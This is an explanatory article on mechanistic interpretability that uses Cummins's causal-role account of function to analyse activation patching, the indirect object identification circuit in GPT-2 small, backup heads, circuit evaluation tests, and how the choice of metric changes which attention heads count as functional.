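# How metrics and corrupted inputs decide which neural network components count as functional

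## What it means for a part of a neural network to have a function

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains how neural networks produce their outputs by examining what their internal parts do. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the parameters through small corrections over many examples, and people can use the finished network without knowing how it works inside. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one common way to study these workings, called reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose a functional role for each part, and test the proposals.

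In practice, researchers say a part has a function when altering it changes how well the network does some task. Philosophers of biology have argued about the word "function" for much longer, mostly using hearts and kidneys as examples. One of their accounts closely fits the interpretability experiments and shows what a claim about function must specify before anyone can check it.

### Functions as contributions to a capacity

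The account comes from Cummins (1975), who argued in *Functional Analysis* that a part's function helps explain what the larger system can do. For example, the heart's pumping helps explain how vertebrates move oxygen around their bodies. Other philosophers at the time, such as Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, thought a part's function explained why the part is present, so that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Cummins objected that what a heart does doesn't cause it to be there, and that an artificial pump would also circulate the blood.

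His definition involves a part, a system that contains the part, a capacity of that system, and an analysis of the capacity. An analysis breaks the capacity down into simpler abilities and shows how their organized exercise adds up to it. Slightly reworded, with plain letters for his Greek ones, the definition runs:

A part *x* functions as an F in a system *s*, relative to an analysis A of the capacity of *s* to G, if and only if

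1. *x* is able to F in *s*, and
2. A explains appropriately and adequately how *s* is able to G, and does so partly by citing the ability of *x* to F.

The heart's ability to pump is part of the standard explanation of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, so relative to transport the heart functions as a pump. Its beating sound is not part of that explanation, so relative to transport the sound is a side effect. This can change when a different capacity is being explained. Cummins allows that if a psychologist were explaining some mental disposition by the regular thumping in a person's chest, it would not even seem odd to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification only because people usually have circulation in mind.

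Two more of Cummins's examples bear on neural networks. In the first, a factory assembly line makes several products. What a worker does may be irrelevant to the line's capacity to make one product but be that worker's function with respect to another, so a statement of the function has to specify the product. The second example is his own left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from his blood even though the right kidney could do this alone. Nagel had analyzed functions as necessary conditions, but Cummins used the kidney to show that a part can have a function even if the system could manage without it.

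"Appropriately and adequately" in the definition are matters of degree. Cummins thought an analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the capacity and very different in kind from it, and when much of the explanation depends on how the parts are organized. Critics complain that, even with these criteria, too many things count as having functions under the account.

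A rival account defines function by history. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, argues that the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favored it. On this view, the heart's function is to pump, regardless of which capacity anyone wants to explain, and a heart too damaged to pump still has that function but fails to perform it. On Cummins's account, such a heart lacks the function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) points out. The philosopher Garson extends selected-effect functions to things that never reproduce, such as neurons that outlast other neurons because of what they do. This raises the question whether training selects parts of an artificial network in a similar way. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, as cumulative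 selection on parameters, even though the gradient steers the variation. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds it less clear that language models undergo the relevant kind of selection. The experiments that interpretability researchers run on finished networks do not settle this, because they test what a part contributes now, which is function in Cummins's sense, often called causal-role function.

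### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a score to every token that might come next. Much of the research on function uses GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position in the text and carries through all its layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the running total. A head "attends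 to" a word when it gives that word's position a large weight. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back to the running total.

Because every component adds and none erases, the final vector at a position is a sum:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives this additive form as the reason researchers can examine each head's contribution separately. However, a head in layer 9 computes its output from whatever earlier components have added, so changing an early head can alter many of the later terms in the sum. The additive form also lets a component draw on the output of any earlier component, including one several layers back. Researchers call each such connection an edge. The numbers that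 a component outputs on a particular prompt are its activation.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose that only three tokens were possible, with logits of 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 2 for "London". "Paris" would get a probability of about 0.79. If the logit of "London" rose to 4, the probability of "Paris" would fall to about 0.47, but its logit would still be 2 higher than that of "Rome". A researcher would therefore find a large change by measuring the probability of "Paris", but none by measuring the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

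Attention heads and MLP blocks are convenient to study because engineers built the network out of them, but they may not be the parts that matter for an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that structural parts often don't correspond to meaningful roles. Most circuit experiments still use heads and MLP blocks.

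### Activation patching, run by run

The main tool for testing what a component contributes is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the answer is "Rome". In this version of the method, the two landmark names have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. The researcher then runs the model three times.

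- **Clean run.** The model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves the activations of the components under study.
- **Corrupted run.** The model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
- **Patched run.** The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, the researcher overwrites its activation with the one saved from the clean run. Later components then compute their own outputs with this foreign value in the running total.

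If the patched run yields "Paris", or at least moves the scores toward "Paris", the saved activation carried information about the Eiffel Tower that the rest of the model could use. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 4 above that of "Rome" in the clean run and 4 below it in the corrupted run, a gap of 8. A patch that narrows the deficit from 4 to 2 restores a quarter of that gap, so the component scores 0.25. The researcher repeats the patched run for every head or MLP block and decides how far a component must stand out from the others to count. Zhang and Nanda, for example, counted an attention head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect.

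Patching clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can supply the right answer by itself, restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so denoising finds both. Corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still works, so noising one head at a time finds neither. This is the case of Cummins's left kidney, and a researcher who used only noising would deny each head a function that, by Cummins's definition, it may well have. If the model instead needs both heads at once, noising finds them and denoising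 one at a time misses them.

Researchers can also ablate a component, or remove its signal, without a second prompt by replacing its activation with zeros or with an average over many prompts. Using a second prompt lets them control which information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that activations on "The Colosseum is in" reflect many facts, including that the sentence is in English, concerns the Colosseum, and states a location. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that track the language, while using activations from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. A component that behaves the same way on both prompts is not identified, however much the model depends on it.

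### From an experiment to a capacity

A patching score applies to one component, but an explanation of how the model does a task usually involves many. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a subset of components and edges that together carry out the task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that several earlier projects had followed and presents an algorithm, ACDC, that automates part of it. Researchers first "choose a metric and dataset that elicit the desired model behavior". They then decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into whole heads or single neurons, and patch repeatedly to discard every component and edge that the behavior does not seem to need. They repeat the process with slightly different prompts or a different division of the network until the explanation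 satisfies them.

Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with Hanna, Liu and Variengien's study of GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number larger than 17. Hanna and colleagues measured this behavior as the probability the model assigns to numbers above 17 minus the probability it assigns to the rest. For comparison, they wrote corrupted sentences that were not biased against any particular ending. They traced the greater-than operation to MLP blocks in late layers, then found earlier components, including some attention heads, that identify the value of the year.

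In Cummins's vocabulary, this is a functional analysis, and the terms line up as follows.

| Cummins's definition | Circuit experiment | Greater-than example |
|---|---|---|
| Containing system | The whole model | GPT-2 small |
| Capacity to be explained | Prompts and metric | Favoring end years later than the start year |
| Part | Component | A late MLP block |
| What the part does | Proposed role | Raising the logits of years after 17 |
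| Analysis | Circuit, with a role for each component | Early components register "17", and late ones favor larger numbers |
| No separate term | Corrupted prompt | Sentences that rule out no ending |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Craver drew explicitly on Cummins for his account of mechanisms in neuroscience. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the same tradition to deep networks and reproduces Craver's diagram, which shows a system doing one thing and, below it, its parts doing others. Cummins remarked that analyses of cognitive capacities usually take the form of flow charts or programs, and a circuit diagram is close to a flow chart.

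The row for the capacity is the most important. The patching scores refer to a specific set of sentences and a formula that turns the model's output into a number, though in conversation a researcher would call the capacity "comparing years". A researcher who checked only whether the single most probable ending was a valid year would be measuring a slightly different capacity under the same name.

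The corrupted prompt further narrows the capacity being explained. Cummins asks how a system is able to do something, whereas patching addresses why its output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, such as why it answers "Paris" and not "Rome", or why 17 rules out the lower numbers when another start year would not. Some components may make GPT-2 small continue with two digits of any kind. They would do so on both prompts and therefore score near zero, even though the model could not do the task without them.

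The table also lists the part and what it does on separate lines, and a patching score identifies only the part. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behavior, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. They cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one song region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. A related complication occurs in language models, where later components can partly make up for the loss of an ablated attention head. To identify a function in Cummins's sense, researchers have to say what a component does and derive predictions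 from that description, such as which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

Once the model, prompts and metric are fixed, the result of a patching experiment is a causal fact. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, set out the interventionist view of causation, on which causal claims concern what would change if someone manipulated part of a system, and patching is such a manipulation. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same choices should get the same number. But researchers have not agreed on which choices to make. Zhang and Nanda observed that each paper tended to have its own method of corrupting prompts and its own metric, and they worried that published findings might depend heavily on these choices.

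Cummins's account can accommodate some of this dependence, since a worker on an assembly line may matter for one product and not for another. The dependence is harder to accept when two researchers believe they are explaining the same capacity. Suppose both study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. One might measure the probability of that name, while the other measures how much the model favors it over a wrong name. Or they might use the same measure but corrupt the prompt differently. In either case, they may assign functions to different heads.

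## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. It traced the behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads and proposed a role for each class of heads, which makes it a functional analysis in Cummins's sense. Later researchers have often tested new methods on the same circuit, and their results show that which components count as part of it depends on how they measure and intervene.

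### The task

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct completion is "Mary". The first clause names two people. The second repeats the name of one of them, the subject, who gives something to the other, the indirect object. To choose correctly, the model has to use the fact that "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once.

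The researchers generated their prompts from 15 templates. One produces prompts such as "Friends John and Mary found a ring at the school. John gave it to". They filled each template with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each template has a version with the first two names swapped, so the model cannot succeed by always choosing the name in a certain position. All the inserted words are one token long, which keeps positions aligned across prompts from the same template.

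Wang and colleagues measured performance mainly by the logit difference, here the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 means that the indirect object is about 35 times as probable as the subject. The average probability of the indirect object was only 49% because the model also gives some probability to words that are not names. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, shows this on one prompt about John giving Mary a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a probability of 70%, "the" 4.7%, "John" 4.5% and "them" 4.1%.

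### How the information travels

A simple procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Wang and colleagues report that several classes of attention heads in the circuit carry out this procedure. They label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting both from 0, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

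| Class | Heads | Position where they act | What they mainly attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | The first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | The first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | The second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
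| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies from head to head |

The circuit detects the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and add information about its position to the residual stream. Induction heads provide the same information with the help of a previous token head. In "Mary and John went", the previous token head acts at "went" and records that the word before it was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads match the name to this record, attend to "went", and produce a signal indicating that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared.

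Induction heads are better known for continuing repeated sequences. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", they attend to "Potter" and raise its score. Wang and colleagues confirmed that heads 5.5 and 6.9 do this on repeated strings of random tokens. In the IOI circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to the repeated name. Like the worker on Cummins's assembly line, a head can have one function in continuing repeated text and another in choosing a name.

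The S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject, act at the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. They attend to the second "John" and bring the information that the name is repeated to this position. This information steers the name mover heads away from "John" and toward "Mary", which they attend to with an average weight of 0.59. The name movers raise the score of the name they attend to.

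The two negative name movers attend to names much as the regular name movers do, but they lower the scores of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The backup name movers do little of the name moving until researchers disable the regular name movers.

### Path patching

The researchers traced the circuit backward from the output. Ordinary activation patching was too imprecise, because a change to an early head can reach the output through many later heads. They introduced path patching to isolate the connection between one head, the sender, and a chosen receiver, which can be the final vector or one of the inputs of a later head. An attention head has three kinds of input: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The match between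 query and key determines the attention weight, and the value supplies the information that the head moves.

The method requires four runs of the model.

1. Run the IOI prompt and save all the activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", and save those activations too. Wang and colleagues call these ABC prompts.
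3. Run the IOI prompt with the sender's activation from the ABC prompt, while holding every other attention head at its value from the first run. Save what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the IOI prompt again, replace only the receiver's input with the saved value, and let all later components respond. Compare the logit difference with that of the first run.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route that passes through them. The remaining effect travels from sender to receiver either directly or through MLP blocks, which the method recomputes. Path patching as Wang and colleagues used it is a form of noising, because it puts corrupted activations into a clean run. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method from a single sender to any set of routes through a network.

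With the final vector as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. These results located the name movers and negative name movers but did not establish what they do. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

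Next, they took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. To learn what these heads transmit, they patched in their outputs from prompts with different names or a different name order. Two signals turned out to matter. One identifies the repeated name itself, and the other identifies the position of its first occurrence. A simple sum predicts the resulting logit difference with an average error of 7% of its normal value:

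logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when it points to the indirect object instead of the subject. The name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary". This result is better evidence about a head's role than a patching score alone, because it links specific information in the head's output to a specific change in the answer.

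Another round of path patching identified the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in their outputs caused a drop at least 88% as large as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. There is less evidence about how these earlier heads produce the signal. Wang and colleagues looked at where the heads attend but did not have time for further checks on the parameters.

The researchers also used their account of the circuit to predict errors. If the model depends on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it less accurate. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The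 researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### The choices behind the circuit

Wang and colleagues had to settle on a metric, a comparison, a replacement for removed signals and a type of component.

The logit difference is positive exactly when the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. A further argument for the metric, from TransformerLens, is that it cancels out other parts of the task. To complete the sentence, the model must also predict that a person comes next, and that a name fits better than "her" or "the". Components that do this raise the logits of both names about equally, so they have little effect on the difference. Averaging over prompts in which each name takes each role also removes a general preference for one name, such as a built-in advantage of about 1 logit for "John" over "Mary".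 The metric therefore measures only the choice between the two names, and a head that only helps GPT-2 small predict that some name comes next will not appear in the circuit.

The researchers chose the ABC prompts for the comparison because these prompts keep the grammar of the IOI sentences but have no single right answer. They used them in path patching and in ablations, in which they replaced a head's activation with its average over ABC prompts.

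Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would leave too much information in place. The names vary from prompt to prompt, so an average obscures which name occurs twice. But every IOI prompt repeats some name, and the average output of a duplicate token head would still carry that fact to later heads. The researchers used such averages in an earlier version of the work and found that ablating the duplicate token and induction heads had little effect, although both classes now belong to the circuit.

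"Interpretability in the Wild" replaced head outputs with their averages rather than with zeros because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the usual level of a head's output, and zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. The paper computed a separate average for each template and position. The fifth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another, so averaging over all the templates together would have mixed grammatical roles and removed information that the ablation was meant to preserve.

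Finally, Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, because the task requires moving information between positions and no other component does this. They left the MLP blocks running throughout. Ablating one MLP block at a time did little harm, except for the first, whose removal made the model favor the wrong name. Ablating all the others together also made it favor the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.1. The model therefore needs MLP blocks for the task, although the circuit lists none. The circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues also report a figure of 1.1%, which counts each head separately at every token position.

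### Heads that take over when others fail

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads with similar functions. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues simultaneously ablated the three they had found. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found other heads that now moved the name to the output. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like regular name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to the subject. The membership changed as the work developed. The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the total as 28 heads, and according to a note in TransformerLens, the latest version added head 9.0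 as a backup and removed 11.3. Wang and colleagues report that the exact selection of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

More recent measurements support the idea that these heads compensate for the loss. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. They also prove that measurements on single heads in an undamaged model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head, since neither affects the output.

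Cummins's example of the two kidneys doesn't quite cover this case, because both kidneys filter blood all the time, whereas a fully dormant head contributes nothing until other heads are removed. Such a head has no function relative to choosing a name in the intact model, but it may have one relative to choosing a name after damage. Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit, which broadened the capacity they were explaining to cover choosing a name after damage.

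Why the model has such backups remains unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might encourage redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Some of the compensation may not involve a backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed compensation in many models on ordinary text, where it was partial and varied greatly between prompts. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to layer normalization, which rescales the final vector before the model computes the logits. Removing a head often makes that vector shorter, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the negative name movers in the IOI circuit also contribute to the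 repair, through a different mechanism from that of the backups.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit C of a model M. They write F(M) for the model's average logit difference on IOI prompts, and F(C) for the average when they ablate every head outside the circuit.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, and the circuit scored 87% of the model's 3.56. But an average can hide differences on individual prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that this circuit had a faithfulness of about 96% under mean ablation but reproduced only 15% of the model's errors.

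A circuit can also be faithful yet leave out whole mechanisms. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two identical circuits, C1 and C2, joined by OR, so that either can produce the answer alone. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only C1 will measure a perfect match, because F(C1) and F(M) are both 3, even though C1 is only half of what the model uses.

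The completeness test exposes the omission by removing the same components from the circuit and from the model. For every set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the OR example, let K be all of C1. The proposed circuit is now empty and scores 0, while the model still has C2 and scores 3, so the incompleteness is 3.

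The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and entire classes of heads, and found only small scores. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that increased the score, and reached scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The faithfulness result is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers could not explain why removing such mixtures affected the model and the circuit so differently.

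"Interpretability in the Wild" also describes a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, which made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Removing random heads or entire classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search. The case for the larger circuit therefore rests on its results under the random and whole-class removals.

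Minimality asks whether each component is needed. In the OR example, a circuit that includes both C1 and C2 is complete, but removing one component *v* of C1 changes nothing while C2 still works. The test therefore allows the researcher to remove another set K first:

minimality score of *v* = |F(C without K and *v*) − F(C without K)|

If K is C2, removing *v* lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, which shows that *v* matters. Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for every head in the IOI circuit, but some heads barely passed. After other heads had been removed, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

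Removing both negative name movers from the circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above that of the full model. They still count as necessary because the test uses the absolute size of the change, so a head can qualify by making the measured performance worse. A researcher who required each head to help the model favor the right name would have left both out.

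## How the metric selects components

Wang and colleagues judged the heads of the IOI circuit by the logit difference between the two names. Other researchers measure the same behavior by the probability of the correct name, or by the KL divergence, which compares the model's predictions for every token in its vocabulary. A head can matter a great deal under one metric and not at all under another.

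### Three formulas for the patching effect

In a denoising experiment, the patching effect is the improvement over the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda calculate it in three ways. Take a prompt whose correct answer is "Mary" and whose wrong answer is "John", and write LD for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The effect on the logit difference is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

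The division gives the share of the gap that the patch restores, as in the Eiffel Tower example. A component that works against the correct answer gets a negative value.

The effect on probability is a plain subtraction:

P(Mary) patched − P(Mary) corrupted

The KL divergence from one distribution P to another distribution Q is the sum, over all tokens *t*, of P(*t*) × ln(P(*t*) / Q(*t*)). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The patching effect is the amount by which the patch brings the output closer to the clean output:

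KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

Normalizing the logit difference is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference by 1 on each of two prompts, and the gap between clean and corrupted runs is 8 on one prompt and 0.5 on the other. The scores are 0.125 and 2, and their average of 1.06 suggests that the patch restored the full gap. Averaging the increases and the gaps before dividing gives 0.24. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes many of the extremely poor scores that circuits receive on single prompts to this kind of ratio rather than to defects in the circuits. The software library presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues,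 2026) marks a normalized score as invalid if the gap is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

### A worked example

Suppose "Mary", "John" and "the" are the only possible tokens, with logits of 4, 1 and 3 in the full model. A researcher removes one head at a time and compares the output with the full model's.

| | Logits of "Mary", "John", "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence from the full model |
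|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4, 1, 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Without head A | 3, 0, 3 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Without head B | 4, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Without head C | 5, 1, 3 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

The probability of "Mary" in the full model is *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹ + *e*³), or 54.6 / 77.4. For the KL divergence without head A, "Mary" contributes 0.260, "John" 0.013 and "the" −0.164, which add up to about 0.11.

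Removing head A leaves the logit difference unchanged, while removing head B lowers it by 1. But removing A lowers the probability of "Mary" by 0.22, compared with only 0.04 for B, and also produces a larger KL divergence. A researcher who could include only one head in the circuit would choose B based on the logit difference and A based on either of the other metrics.

Head C works against the correct answer, as the negative name movers do, so removing it raises both the logit difference and the probability. The KL divergence is 0.09, close to the value for A, so it does not distinguish A, which helps the model produce "Mary", from C, which hinders it.

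The disagreement over A and B has a simple source. The probability of "Mary" is a product:

P(Mary) = P(Mary or John) × P(Mary, given that the answer is Mary or John)

In the full model this is 0.74 × 0.95. Without A it is 0.51 × 0.95, and without B it is 0.76 × 0.88. Head A helps the model predict one of the two names at all, and head B helps it pick the right one. The logit difference depends only on the second factor, which equals 1 / (1 + *e*^(−LD)). Probability depends on both factors, and the KL divergence also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among other words. In Cummins's terms, the metrics specify different capacities, and A has a function relative to probability but not to logit difference.

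### What each metric detected in GPT-2 small

Zhang and Nanda compared the metrics on real attention heads, patching the output of one head at a time. For three of the experiments, the table lists the heads that passed their cutoff of two standard deviations. In the second experiment, they replaced both names in the first clause with unrelated ones. The third used the greater-than task, with 01 as the start year in the corrupted prompt.

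| Experiment | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" changed to "Mary" | Helpful: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9. Harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | Helpful: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9. Harmful: 10.7 | Helpful: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9. Harmful: 10.7, 11.10 |
| IOI, names in the first clause changed | Helpful: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0. Harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | Helpful: 9.9 | Helpful: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
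| Greater-than | Helpful: 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | Helpful: 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | Helpful: 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1. Harmful: 10.7 |

In the first experiment, the probability metric misses one negative name mover, head 11.10. The correct answer to the corrupted prompt is "John", so the model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability cannot go below zero, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. The cutoff for a harmful head was an effect of −0.027, so patching a head had to remove nearly all of the probability of "Mary" for the head to count. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which did not meet the cutoff.

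To test this explanation, Zhang and Nanda used the ABC prompts, with their three unrelated names. The probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative name mover. The logit difference, which has no lower limit, still detected both. When they instead added random noise to the second "John", the probability of "Mary" was 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads.

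This floor results from combining probability with denoising. A noising experiment starts from the clean run, where "Mary" has a probability of about one half. Disabling a negative name mover can raise that probability considerably, so the same metric can detect the head.

The floor doesn't explain every result in the table. In the second experiment, the KL divergence also misses both negative name movers, although it can grow without limit as the probability of "Mary" approaches zero. Probability detects only one of the three name movers there, even though these heads raise the score of "Mary". This is probably because probability grows exponentially with the logit, so the largest effect is much larger than the others and also raises the standard deviation that they must exceed.

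The greater-than results show a weakness in the logit difference when a task has many right answers. Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all the years above the start year and subtracted the logits of all the years below it. For a start year ending in 45, there are 54 higher endings and 45 lower ones. If each ending is a single token, a component that raised the logit of every two-digit ending by 1 would increase this metric by 9 without helping the model compare years. In the IOI task, equal shifts like these cancel.

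*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes the logit difference as the standard metric for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers as the standard metric for greater-than. The two metrics are not equivalent, even though both subtract a value for the wrong answer. In the three-token example, the probability difference falls by 0.21 without head A and by 0.10 without head B, so it still ranks A higher. Some differences between the published IOI and greater-than circuits may therefore come from the choice of metric.

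The metrics disagreed more widely on a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Zhang and Nanda tested each head separately at each position and detected seven head-position pairs with the logit difference, three with the KL divergence and two with probability. They detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position with all three metrics, and these usually had the largest effects.

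### Where a model recalls a fact

A metric can also change where in the prompt a computation seems to happen. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed that language models retrieve a fact in their MLP blocks at the last token of the fact's subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt about that landmark. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored five neighboring MLP blocks at a time and summed the effects across layers.

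When the researchers replaced the subject with another subject, the effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effects measured by logit difference were larger at the middle tokens. The probability results alone would support a claim that the model handles the fact mainly at one position. The logit difference results support that claim much less, although the model, facts and patches are the same.

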